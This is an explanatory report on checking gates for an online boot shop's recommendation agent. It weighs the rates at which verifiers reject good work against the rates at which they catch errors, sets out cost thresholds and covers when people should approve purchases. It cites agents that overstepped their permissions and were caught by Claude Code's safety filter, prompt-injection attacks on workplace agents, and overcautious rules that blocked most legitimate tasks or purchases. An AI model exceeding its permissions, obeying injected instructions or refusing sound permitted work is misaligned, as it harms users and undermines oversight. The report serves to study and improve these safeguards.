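For the outdoor shop, the live catalogue serves the same purpose as the directory. When the shopper comes back to pair D, the gate should fetch pair D's record from the catalogue again and treat "waterproof" as an unchecked claim, no matter how many earlier notes repeat it.

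## How often gates reject correct items

Removing or rewriting an item helps the shopper only if something was wrong with it. A few recent studies measure both how many errors checkers catch and how much correct work they reject, though mostly on tasks other than recommending products.

### Finished retail tasks

A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs its tools and checks its work. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested one part of a harness, a verifier, on simulated customer service for an online shop. Six models attempted 16 tasks, such as exchanging an item, up to three times each. After each attempt, the model that had made it read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and accepted or rejected the work. The benchmark's hidden test determined whether the agent had completed the task.

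The verifier rejected 16 of 92 correct attempts (17%) and 83 of 137 faulty ones (61%). Faulty attempts that the system accepted as complete fell from 57.2% of all attempts to 21.0%. The check cost less than one US cent per attempt.

About 84% of the rejections were right, but only because the agents failed so often. If an agent failed 5% of the time and the verifier still rejected correct and incorrect work at the same rates, about 85% of the rejections would be of correct work.

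The rates also changed with the setting. On a smaller set of airline tasks, the verifier again stopped 61% of faulty attempts (25 of 41) but rejected 41% of correct ones (7 of 17). With so few correct attempts, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. In retail runs where the agents also had a plan, a memory and a repair step, the verifier stopped only 42% of faulty attempts and rejected 10% of correct ones.

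The verifier had no access to the shop's database, which may explain some of the false rejections. If the visible messages didn't mention that an exchange had gone through, correct work could look unfinished. A catalogue gate can avoid this by fetching the record itself.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the verifier's monetary value. But they count a correct attempt as a success even if the verifier rejected it, so the estimate leaves out the cost of false rejections.

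### A second look by the same model

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a gate for agents that check records against written requirements, for example to decide whether a security report is ready for investigation. PRIME fixes in advance which combinations of checks justify each conclusion, and a separate program rejects any conclusion that lacks the required checks. An agent that could see the requirements and its own results still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of 480 tasks without the gate, and on none with it.

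Those checks were exact lookups. In another 240 tasks, the agent, an older open-weight model, had to judge texts, for example whether a clinical trial admits only adults. The correct answers came from registry fields that the agent couldn't see. The same model then answered each question again, seeing only the question and the text. The program accepted a judgment only if both answers agreed.

The second look rejected 46 of 262 correct judgments (18%) and 19 of 25 wrong ones (76%), so 71% of its rejections were of correct judgments. Unjustified conclusions fell from 4.6% of tasks to 0.8%.

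These refusals lowered the agent's score for supported conclusions only from 57.5 to 55.1 out of 100, because the agent could still report a weaker conclusion. In a different test, on the 480 tasks with exact checks, Khosravi and Huo let the gate accept only the strongest conclusion. The agent then reached a conclusion on 9.8% of the tasks that had an answer, compared with 99.0% when it could report weaker ones. A shop can similarly withhold a doubtful claim but keep the item. If the gate wrongly doubts that pair A is "good for beginners", the reply can still include the boots without that phrase.

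A gate can also lose good results by making the agent stop early. On the same 480 tasks, adding the gate lowered the score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent settled for the first conclusion the gate allowed. The score rose to 45.5 when PRIME listed the checks that could still justify a stronger conclusion, and to 59.2, the maximum possible, when PRIME ran those checks itself. For pair B, whose short name doesn't match its catalogue title, the gate could return "no exact title match, look up the product ID" instead of just rejecting the name.

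### True medical claims that a verifier refuted

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) studies a system that checks long answers claim by claim. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1 mini split each answer into claims, compared them with passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, and marked each one supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote refuted claims in up to three attempts. Three runs with each of four search set-ups produced 1,920 final answers.

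The researchers audited all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on its first pass. Of these, 284 (47%) were real errors, which a doctor confirmed. The verifier had misjudged 235. Another 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

The same doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From this sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong. These figures imply that the verifier caught roughly 39% of wrong claims, though this rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. They also imply that the verifier refuted only about 2% of correct claims, which was still enough to make nearly half of its refutations mistaken.

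The paper reports that errors fell from 284 to 32, but the first figure counts claims and the second counts final answers (1.7% of them). Counted as claims, 49 errors remained. That figure includes only claims the verifier still refuted at the end, so it omits any errors the verifier accepted.

Correction introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%). After grouping repeated claims, the auditors found 75 distinct correct claims that the verifier had misjudged. Rewriting turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. Similarly, if a shop's gate wrongly rejects "waterproof" for pair A, the agent may "correct" the reply by telling the shopper that the boots let in water.

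Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 refuted claims again, using the same passages. It refuted 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the verifier had misjudged. Rejecting a claim only when both models refuted it would have kept 82% of the system's catches and about halved these mistakes. PRIME's second look could only add rejections, because it re-examined judgments that the gate would otherwise have accepted. For a shop that is mainly worried about hiding good boots, a second look would be more useful on the items its gate rejects.

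### How far these figures apply to a catalogue

| What the checker judged | Source of truth | Bad work stopped | Good work refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished retail tasks | Benchmark's hidden test | 61% | 17% |
| Finished airline tasks | Benchmark's hidden test | 61% | 41% |
| Judgments about texts | Hidden registry fields | 76% | 18% |
| Medical claims | Human audit and a doctor's review | about 39% | about 2% |

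None of these checkers tested whether a shop sells an item. The retail tasks come closest, but the verifier there judged a whole customer service task from a few messages. Looking up a product ID is much easier, so a catalogue gate could do far better. A gate that has only a name may not, since the best title matcher tested earlier still rejected 12% of real items.

The arithmetic of rare errors still applies to a shop's agent. Rewriting correct claims would probably do damage there too, since the agent would rewrite them with the same kind of model.

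A shop can't tell from the type of checker whether its own gate will be too strict or too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers used in training models, finds that those built on language models tend to accept too much. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On other test sets, a specialised checker passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

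### Checks that reject every correct answer

Many gates rely on rules written as code, which a model can also write. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a check for each of 222 tasks, including changes to shop orders. They then ran the checks on 4,993 solutions known to be correct or faulty. The correct solutions included valid variants, which differed in wording or method but still met every requirement.

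Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of faulty solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution they were run on, and therefore caught all the faulty ones.

In one task, an order contained three office items: a keyboard, headphones and a chair. The check used a list of keywords to find office items, but the list didn't include headphones, so it found two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions. A shop could easily make the same mistake by requiring "boot" in an item's title. That rule would reject pair B, which the catalogue lists as "Haldon Trek HT20 Brown".

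Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks to see why testing hadn't revealed the problem. For eight, the model had tried only solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. For the other eight, the model submitted the check even though no correct solution had ever passed it.

On average, the models accepted 79% of correct solutions on tasks where they only had to compare tool calls and their arguments with what the task required, but only 28% on tasks where they had to judge an agent's actions or their effects. Checking a claim against a catalogue record is more like checking a tool call, but a gate with a 79% acceptance rate would still reject about one good item in five.

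### Rules that block their own conditions

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written company policies into rules that block an agent's tool calls. One retail policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookups it needed to identify the customer, so no conversation could have succeeded.

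A catalogue gate could block itself in the same way. Suppose a rule stops the agent from using any product name that the gate hasn't confirmed, and a developer applies it to catalogue searches as well as replies. The agent then can't search for "Haldon Trek", so the gate can never confirm pair B.

A program can find this fault before the rule goes live. For each rule, it lists the tools that can satisfy the rule's condition and stops the rule from blocking them. NOMOS does this, and also looks for rules that need a tool the company doesn't have or read a field that the tool doesn't accept. When Yu and colleagues switched off all of NOMOS's rule checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. But the program examines each rule separately, so it misses pairs of rules that block each other.

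Other rules are well formed but wrong. Under one telecoms policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The model reversed this and wrote a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by testing the rule on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

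A shop can do the same with old replies, especially those that led to purchases the customer kept. A successful conversation can still contain a mistake, so a blocked reply isn't always a false rejection. But if a rule blocks nearly all the replies from successful conversations, someone should review it before launch.

A rule that works as intended can also block many legitimate tasks. In one test, an agent handled workplace chat tasks while attackers hid instructions in the text it read. One rule never took effect because it looked for a field that the tools didn't have. NOMOS replaced it with a rule that let the agent send things only to recipients the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 cases to none, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the recipient by reading,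 which the new rule didn't allow.

### Testing a gate for both errors

These failures suggest how a shop should test its own gate.

1. **Collect drafts from before the gate.** If the shop examines only items that passed, as Flipkart did, it will never see a false rejection. As in the extraction test, the testers may have to add bad items.
2. **Label each item as good or bad without looking at the gate's verdict.** The labellers also need evidence that doesn't share the gate's mistakes. Yu and colleagues compared their airline rules with a separate, handwritten set, which agreed with all 228 refusals. But when they looked more closely at some of the refusals, they found four that were wrong. Both sets of rules blocked every change to a basic-economy booking, although the policy allows a change of cabin.
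3. **Add valid variants and near misses.** The variants should all pass, and the near misses should all fail.
4. **Test the test.** Run one dummy gate that passes everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the exact catalogue wording. If any of them does well, the test needs more bad items, more good items or more variants. Yin and colleagues used similar dummies to screen their own test. They also dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the answer checks supplied with the tasks were faulty.
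5. **Run the real gate several times.** In the cardiology study, only about 12% of the real errors that the verifier caught in three runs were caught in all three. If the gate crashes or gives no verdict, count the item as rejected if the shopper wouldn't see it.

For the outdoor shop, the third step might produce these examples:

| Record | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A costs £110 | "£110.00", "£10 under your £120 budget" | "£100", "£11" |
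| Pair A weighs 1.2 kg | "1,200 g", "2.6 lb" | "2.8 lb" |
| Pair B is the Haldon Trek HT20 Brown | "Haldon Trek", "the brown Haldon HT20" | "Haldon Trail", "Haldon Trek HT30" |

The shop should report the catch rate and the false rejection rate together, with the counts behind them. Yin and colleagues combine the two rates into a score, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, in percentage points. A gate that passes everything or rejects everything scores 0. On this scale, Zhang and colleagues' verifier scores 43 on retail tasks and 20 on airline tasks, although its catch rate was 61% on both. The score is useful for spotting a bad gate, but it weights the two errors equally, which may not suit a particular shop.

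The number of good items determines how precise the false rejection rate is. If the rate is 5%, a test with 200 good items has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 1,800. Five variants of the same boot don't count as five separate boots, because a fault in the gate may affect all of them.

Once the gate is live, the shop should keep checking samples of both accepted and rejected items. It can look more often at doubtful cases, as long as it adjusts the totals afterwards. In the cardiology study, the doctor reviewed 89 accepted claims on which a second model had agreed and 11 on which it had disagreed. Two of the 89 were wrong, and so were 3 of the 11. That makes 5% of the sample, but disputed claims made up only 11 of every 300 accepted claims, so the correct estimate is:

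(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

The results also need to be split by popularity, because an overall rate mostly reflects popular items, which appear in more drafts. Models probably know less about rarely sold products, whose records may also be emptier. Suppose a gate wrongly rejects 2% of 900 good bestsellers and 22% of 100 good niche products. Its overall false rejection rate is only 4%, but a shopper with unusual tastes would lose more than one in five suitable items. The shop can test equal numbers of bestsellers, moderate sellers and rarely sold items, then publish each group's two error rates beside the overall figures.

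## Choosing how strict the gate should be

A shop that has measured its gate's two error rates still has to decide how to trade one off against the other. Most checkers produce a score, and lowering the cut-off for rejection stops more bad boots but also more good ones. The best setting depends on how much harm each error does and how often the agent's drafts are wrong.

### What each error costs

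If the gate wrongly rejects pair B, the harm depends on what happens next:

- **A lost sale or answer:** the shopper may have wanted B and nothing else.
- **Another turn:** the shopper has to ask again, or the agent has to ask which limit they can relax.
- **Delay:** the agent may spend several seconds rewriting a reply that was already correct.
- **A false "we don't stock that":** a shopper who asked for B by name may buy it elsewhere and not come back.
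- **Less exposure:** if the gate keeps rejecting a small seller's boots, few people see them.

The last cost is easy for a shop to ignore. If the shopper buys pair A instead of pair B, the shop loses almost nothing, but B's seller loses the whole sale. A shop that sets the gate only by its own profit will therefore make it too strict from a small seller's point of view. Hidden boots also get no clicks or reviews, which later checks could have used as evidence.

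A false acceptance can waste a click, as with the invented pair C, or lead to a return, as when someone buys pair D and gets wet feet. The shop can also lose a customer's trust or be fined. A false claim about an allergen could injure someone.

### Measurements from live systems

Real stock shortages give the closest measurement of what a false "we don't stock that" might cost. Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester (2006), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts*, followed 22,921 customers of a mail-order company that sold bedding. Customers kept 86% of the items that were in stock when they ordered but only 62% of those that were out of stock, cancelling or returning the rest. They also kept fewer of the other items in an order when a given item was out of stock (71.2%) than when it was in stock (83.1%). Over the next 13 months, customers whose whole order had been out of stock ordered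 about 22% less than those who got everything.

These customers could wait for the item, but a shopper who is told "we don't stock that" can't. On the other hand, they had already chosen a particular item and rarely accepted a substitute, while a shopper asking for suggestions may be happy with another boot. The figures are therefore more useful for deciding whether to reject an item the shopper named than whether to drop one of four suggestions.

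A warning can also reduce sales. In an experiment with more than 840,000 customers of the grocery delivery service Instacart, *Disclosing Low Product Availability* found that showing customers availability information made them 25% less likely to buy items that were running low. Adding "we couldn't confirm this" to a sound item may reduce sales in the same way.

On the other hand, some companies have found that more relevant search results lead to more purchases or downloads. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) reports that a better relevance model raised the share of shopping sessions that ended in a purchase by 0.866%. The old model had returned lake salt flavoured potato chips for the search "lake salt". *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) reports that a ranking model trained with extra relevance labels raised the share of App Store searches that led to a download by 0.24%. In *TaoSR1* (2025), however, relevance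 improved but purchases stayed about level.

Those systems mostly changed the order of results. The job site ZipRecruiter tested a filter that removed jobs with low predicted relevance, which is closer to a gate. *Lessons Learned* (Womark, Kharkar and Shrivastrava, 2024) describes a live test of the filter at six levels of strictness. None of them led people to start more applications, and the strictest reduced applications by 2.5% to 7.3%. Revenue fell at every level, by 2.3% to 6.3% at the mildest and 7.8% to 11.6% at the strictest. ZipRecruiter didn't adopt the filter.

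The team then examined 5,000 jobs that had earned money from an application but would have been removed by the filter. A language model labelled about half of them relevant, so these were false rejections. The other half were irrelevant by the written definition, but people had applied for them. Many who searched for "work from home", for example, applied for office jobs. So even a filter that applied the definition perfectly would have lost some revenue. A shop that judges its gate by sales alone has the same problem, because it counts the sale of an unsuitable boot as a success until the customer returns it.

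### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is bad, Ca the cost of a false acceptance and Cr the cost of a false rejection. Passing the item costs p × Ca on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × Cr. Rejecting is cheaper when

p > Cr / (Cr + Ca)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the penalty for a false alarm and the penalty for a miss. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which the penalty is 100 for a false alarm and 500 for a miss, so the threshold is 100/(100 + 500), or one in six.

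Suppose that hiding a good boot costs the outdoor shop £6 on average, because most shoppers buy another pair from the same reply, and showing a bad one costs £24 in returns and lost business. The gate should reject any boot that has more than a 20% chance of being bad (6/30). If only one boot is left in the reply, hiding it might cost the shop the £30 profit on a sale, which raises the threshold to 56% (30/54). The same evidence can therefore justify dropping a boot when the reply has four, but keeping it, with the doubtful claim removed, when it is the only one.

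### The effect of the share of bad items

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 items and 5% of them are bad. The gate catches 90% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

- It stops 45 of the 50 bad items and lets 5 through.
- It also stops 95 of the 950 good items.
- In total it stops 140 items, and 95 of them (68%) are good.

The gate prevents 45 false acceptances but causes 95 false rejections, so it is worth using only if a false acceptance is more than 95/45, or about 2.1, times as harmful as a false rejection. The cost rule gives the same answer. Of the 140 items the gate rejects, 45 (32%) are bad, and 32% is the rule's threshold when Ca is 2.1 times Cr.

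If half the items are bad, the same gate stops 450 bad items and 50 good ones. It is then worth using as long as a false acceptance does more than a ninth as much harm as a false rejection.

| Share of items that are bad | Bad items stopped | Good items stopped | Bad items let through | Gate pays if Ca/Cr is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 1 | 11 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 20 | 0.44 |
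| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.11 |

For a gate with catch rate c and false rejection rate f, and a share m of bad items, the ratio in the last column is f(1 − m) / (cm). This ratio rises as m falls, so improving the agent can make a useful gate harmful even if the gate stays the same. DoorDash's original judge of product details stopped roughly 7 wrong values and rejected about 190 correct ones, so it would have been worth using only if a wrong value did around 27 times as much harm as a missing one.

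If the gate wrongly rejects 10% of good items and its errors are independent, it will remove at least one good item from 34% of replies that contain four (1 − 0.9⁴). To keep that share below 10%, the gate could wrongly reject no more than 2.6% of good items.

### Turning a score into a probability

The rule requires the probability that an item is bad, and a checker's score may not be a probability. A model's stated confidence is especially unreliable, since it hardly differs between items that are in the catalogue and items that aren't. A shop can instead estimate the probability by running the checker on labelled items, grouping them by score and measuring the share of bad items in each group.

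Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, tested two decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each without writing text. When one model was at least 90% confident, 26% of its answers were wrong. Li rescaled this model's scores using half the data from one task, which cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the other half from 22 percentage points to under 3.

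If the testers added bad items to get enough examples, the shop also has to correct for that, or the gate will reject far too many items. Suppose half the test items are bad, but only 5% of the items in real drafts are. The odds of a bad item (the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is good) are then 1 to 1 in the test and 1 to 19 in real drafts, so the shop should divide the odds that the test gives for each score by 19. A score that meant a 50% chance of a bad item in the test means only a 5% chance in use.

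The shop should also choose the threshold on one set of items and test it on another. Li picked thresholds that missed exactly 5% of the relevant cases in one half of the data, then applied them to the other half. The miss rate exceeded 5% in about half of 500 random splits. In the worst 5% of splits, it reached at least 6% to 8% on a task with 800 relevant cases, and 10% to 17% on tasks with 100 to 200. A shop with only a hundred labelled bad items therefore needs a safety margin.

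### More at stake, stricter checks

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which applies a cost rule to documents that an attacker may have planted, assumes that costs depend on where a system is used and not on the individual document. That is too simple for a shop, where one boot's description can include both trivial and serious claims. These ratios are only illustrations:

| Claim | Ca/Cr | Hold back if the chance of error exceeds |
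|---|---|---|
| "Brown" | 1 | 50% |
| "Waterproof", when the shopper asked for it | 4 | 20% |
| "£110", when the limit is £120 | 9 | 10% |
| "Latex-free", to a shopper with a latex allergy | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the example with 5% bad items, 5 of the 860 items that pass are bad, or about 0.6%. That rate is acceptable for the first three claims but about six times too high for the last, which is about an allergen. To make that claim, the shop would need a specification from the maker. Without one, the agent should tell the shopper that it can't confirm the boots are safe for them.

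### Cheap checks first

After the rules run, a fast model can flag possible problems, and a slower model can examine only those.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model checks the action again using step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

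| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through, because it can only overturn a block. If 5% of a shop's items were bad and its gate had these error rates, then for every 1,000 items checked, the second look would save about 77 good ones and let through about 5 more bad ones. It would be worthwhile unless a false acceptance did more than about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. For "latex-free", where a false acceptance could be that harmful, the shop should keep the stricter verdict.

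The harm from a false block also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. In Claude Code, the agent gets the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so a false positive leads to "a single retry", according to Anthropic. A catalogue gate can also make its false rejections less harmful by returning its reasons. A shop can then be stricter with a first draft than with the final one.

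The gate can also send only the middle scores for a second check. If that check costs K and always gives the right answer, it is worth running when p is between K/Ca and 1 − K/Cr. For the boots, where Ca is £24 and Cr is £6, a £1.20 check is worth running when p is between 5% and 80%. The gate should pass the boot below that range and reject it above. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a middle band on requests to a chatbot. The share of unsafe requests that got an answer fell from 4.6% to 3.9%, while the share of harmless requests refused stayed at 4.0%. Only 3.0% of all requests needed a review. The gain may be smaller on new requests, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure it.

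### Delay

A first check that costs little per call may save little money overall. Li placed a decision model in front of a language model that reviewed requests for safety. The first version of the study reported a saving of 23.9%, but it left out the cost of the decision model. With that cost included, the saving was 4.3%. The first check still saved time, because 34% to 41% of requests cleared it in about 0.3 seconds and skipped a review that took several seconds.

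Looking up a record usually takes much less time than having a model write about it. In *A Silent Multi-Agent Recommendation Engine*, Eleuterio, Oliveira and Matos (2026) describe a system that recommends dental and industrial products in 3.4 seconds. Searching for products by meaning took most of that time, while the queries for product records and purchase histories together took under a tenth of a second. They estimate that having a model justify each recommendation would add 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, for a total of about 6. They consider this acceptable because the system works while the shop's 3D scenes load.

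Heavy checking can take far more time and tokens. The in-car assistant that Bouchekir and colleagues built took six times as long as the baseline and used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 82,000.

The gate delays good and bad replies alike, so the calculation should include the delay. In the example with 5% bad items, the 1,000 items might come in 250 replies of four. If the wait in each reply does a fifth as much harm as one false rejection, the delay adds the equivalent of 50 false rejections. The gate is then worth using only if a false acceptance does more than 145/45, or 3.2, times as much harm as a false rejection, up from 2.1 times without the delay.

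### The Decision Gate, a deliberately lenient design

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a Decision Gate, which checks a customer service agent's actions, such as cancelling a booking, before they take effect. The gate intervenes only when it is nearly certain of a problem.

1. Before the agent goes live, a language model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and a program for anything that needs arithmetic or dates.
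2. When the agent proposes an action that changes data, the program compares it with the records.
3. A decision model called Kev reads the conversation and answers the questions, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.
4. If the program finds a violation or the answers break the rule, the gate returns the action with reasons. The agent can correct it, ask the customer for missing information, or resubmit it unchanged if it thinks the action is right.
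5. If the gate flags the action again, it tells the agent to reply to the customer instead. It doesn't check the next proposal, so it can't block the agent forever.

A second check applies when the agent is about to give up or transfer the customer to a person. It looks for troubleshooting steps the agent has skipped and allows one revision.

If Kev's probabilities were accurate, a 95% threshold for rejection would make sense only if a false rejection were 19 times as bad as a false acceptance. But they may not be accurate, and each action is checked with about a dozen or more questions, so even rare false alarms would add up.

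On 260 labelled airline actions, Kev's answers caught 32 of 101 bad ones and flagged 2 of 159 good ones. At those rates, a gate on 1,000 items with 5% bad would stop about 16 bad items and 12 good ones. This would be better than no gate if the ratio of harm from a false acceptance to harm from a false rejection were above about 0.75. Because the test had only two false alarms, the true threshold could be as high as 2.7. The stricter gate in the earlier example needed a ratio of 2.1 to be better than no gate, but it needs nearly 3 to be better than this lenient one. A shop should therefore compare several settings with one another as well as with having no gate.

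A stricter threshold would not have caught 42 of the 101 bad actions. These passed every question because the questions covered the company's policy and not what the customer had asked for. Similarly, a gate that never checks size will not catch a boot in the wrong size, however strict it is.

The researchers compared agents with and without the gate, running every task three times. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

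| Tasks | Agents tested | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms support | 8 | +16.0 | +16.9 |
| Airline bookings | 6 | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| General tool use | 9 | +0.5 | +3.2 |

In telecoms, every agent improved both in the share of tasks it solved on every attempt and in the share it solved at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 went from solving 39.5% of tasks on all three attempts to 80.7%. On airline bookings, the share solved on every attempt fell for two of the six agents. On general tool use, the share solved at least once fell for five of the nine.

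Part of the benefit may come from giving the agent a second chance, not from the gate's judgment. When the researchers flagged every airline action once without checking it, gpt-oss-120b improved as much as it did with the real gate, and random flags helped it just as much. GPT-4.1, however, gained almost nothing from having every action flagged. The telecoms gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. In a single run on airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the program's checks alone raised success from 50% to 68%, while the full gate raised it to 72%.

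The method for limiting false rejections is useful at any threshold. The researchers dropped any question that flagged more than 10% of past actions for its tool, because they assumed real violations are rare. They also showed the language model a sample of the actions its program had flagged and had it fix the bugs, which cut false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct actions. They left the check on giving up off for airline tasks, where it flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise succeeded. In a shop, repairs like these can reduce false rejections without letting more bad boots through, which changing the threshold can't do.

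The Decision Gate's rule of letting the third proposal through unchecked suits a company that mainly fears getting stuck. In a catalogue gate, that rule would let an agent get pair C to the shopper by naming it three times. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes the opposite design, in which the guard permanently blocks an action and alerts a person once the agent runs out of retries.

### When a check breaks

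A check can crash, time out or return an answer that the program can't read. The gate must then block or pass the item without a verdict, and programmers often make that choice by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agents call a model. In 30 of the agents, it found code that carried on with a default when it should have rejected an invalid reply.

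Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, has an optional safety check in which a model judges whether an action complies with a policy. Five of the six ways the code can return a verdict allow the action, including when the model's reply is empty or unreadable and when the request fails. Two later guards would block the action after an error, but the check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. In STORM, a program that writes research articles, a model answers "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate. The code rejects only replies that begin with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves the topic.

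A check can also be designed to pass a draft when the check itself hits an internal error. In Bouchekir and colleagues' system, such a check reports no findings, so that a faulty check can't block a good draft. The program in the Decision Gate treats its own errors the same way.

The cost rule can help a shop choose. If a check breaks at random, the break provides no information about the item, so the chance that the item is bad is the usual share of bad items. If that share is 5%, an ordinary boot with a 20% threshold should pass, but a "latex-free" claim with a 0.1% threshold should not. Some breaks aren't random, though. If the lookup crashes whenever a boot has no record, a gate that passes items on errors will let pair C through every time. A shop should therefore label some of the items whose checks broke and count how many were bad.

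When a check fails to return a verdict, a gate can retry it instead of blocking or passing the item. *AGM* (2026) describes a robot control system that does this. The robot holds its position and tries again after a pause, up to a time limit. A shop's gate could retry once and, if that fails too, remove only the unchecked claim and have the agent say that it can't confirm stock at the moment.

Broken checks can go unnoticed because the agent still seems to work. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), researchers made agents' security services fail on purpose. When the agents carried on with weaker protection, they still completed the task 78% of the time, so a success rate would have hidden most of these cases. A shop needs a separate count of checks that failed to return a verdict. It should also watch the share of items that pass, since a sudden fall may mean a check is rejecting everything.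 Eleuterio and colleagues' recommender attaches a warning when fewer than 75% of candidate products pass, and flags the reply for review when fewer than half do.

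## When a person should approve

When the automatic checks leave an item in doubt, the gate can send the item to the user or a member of staff for review. The user and staff can answer different questions.

A shopper can say whether they want an item, and only they know whether £122 is close enough to £120, but they usually can't tell whether a listing is genuine. If the agent asks "Pair D is waterproof and costs £135, is that all right?", a yes confirms that the price is acceptable but isn't evidence that the boots are waterproof. A staff reviewer can ask the maker, read the label on a box or look into a seller's history, but that takes minutes or longer, which is too slow for most live replies.

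| Case | What the user can decide | What staff can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A costly or non-returnable purchase | Whether to buy it | Usually nothing |
| A safety claim, such as "latex-free" | Whether it matters to them | Whether the maker's specification supports it |
| An unknown seller | Whether to accept a known risk | Whether the seller and listing are genuine |
| A check undecided about taste | Which option they prefer | Nothing |
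| A check undecided about a fact | Usually nothing | Which source is right |

Most items don't need a person's approval. A program can reject the invented pair C, and a shopper who doesn't like pair A can ignore it. The user's approval matters most when the agent is about to spend their money.

### Asking before a purchase

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu and colleagues studied when an agent told to buy something should stop and ask. Fifteen people, each playing the shopper described, judged 270 cases as "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically".

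Of 63 answers, 37 were against buying automatically even when the product suited the shopper, the evidence was complete, the price was normal and returns were allowed. When an unrated seller offered an unexplained discount, 47 of 62 answers were against it. For items that couldn't be returned, nearly everyone chose "confirm first".

The researchers then tested a separate check on proposed purchases. A cheaper model received only the shopper's main concern, such as a tight fit, and the product information. If the information didn't show that the product met the concern, the check replaced the purchase with a question to the user. The researchers applied the check to recorded decisions by sixteen models under five standing instructions, ranging from buying only when confident to buying the best match without asking.

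| Instruction | Weakly supported purchases made without the check | Sound purchases not made without the check | Questions with the check | Questions if the agent always asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 0% | 67% | 0 | 92 |
| Cautious | 0% | 34% | 2 | 197 |
| Neutral | 22% | 6% | 111 | 503 |
| Permissive | 35% | 4% | 176 | 622 |
| Most permissive | 36% | 3% | 181 | 657 |

The most cautious instruction prevented every weakly supported purchase, but it also stopped two thirds of the purchases that had nothing wrong with them.

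The separate check caught all the weakly supported purchases under every instruction. Relying on the agent's own judgment of the evidence would have caught only 60%, because some models rated poor evidence as adequate. The separate check needlessly questioned 2% of well-supported purchases. Under the most permissive instruction, it asked roughly a quarter as many questions as an agent that always asked.

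The perfect catch rate partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They created the weak cases by removing the relevant information or making reviews conflict, and the checking model had to detect these same flaws. Its verdicts matched their labels in 96% of cases, and they acknowledge that the test's design partly explains this agreement. They haven't tested the check on a live shop, where gaps in the evidence may be harder to spot.

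The check also tests only the evidence, so it would let an agent buy a well-documented boot that can't be returned, although nearly everyone in the study wanted to be asked about such purchases. A shop would do better to ask before every purchase by default and let customers relax the rule. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey in which only about one person in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

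Customers will want to relax the approval requirement in different ways. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers typically predicted 79% of that person's other decisions about automatic purchase. In a test on one person's answers, what the model learned from clothes carried over poorly to hotels.

### How much staff review costs

The gate in the earlier example held back 140 of every 1,000 items. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 4.7 hours. An agent that drafts 10,000 items a day would need 47 hours of daily review, or about eight people reviewing for six hours each.

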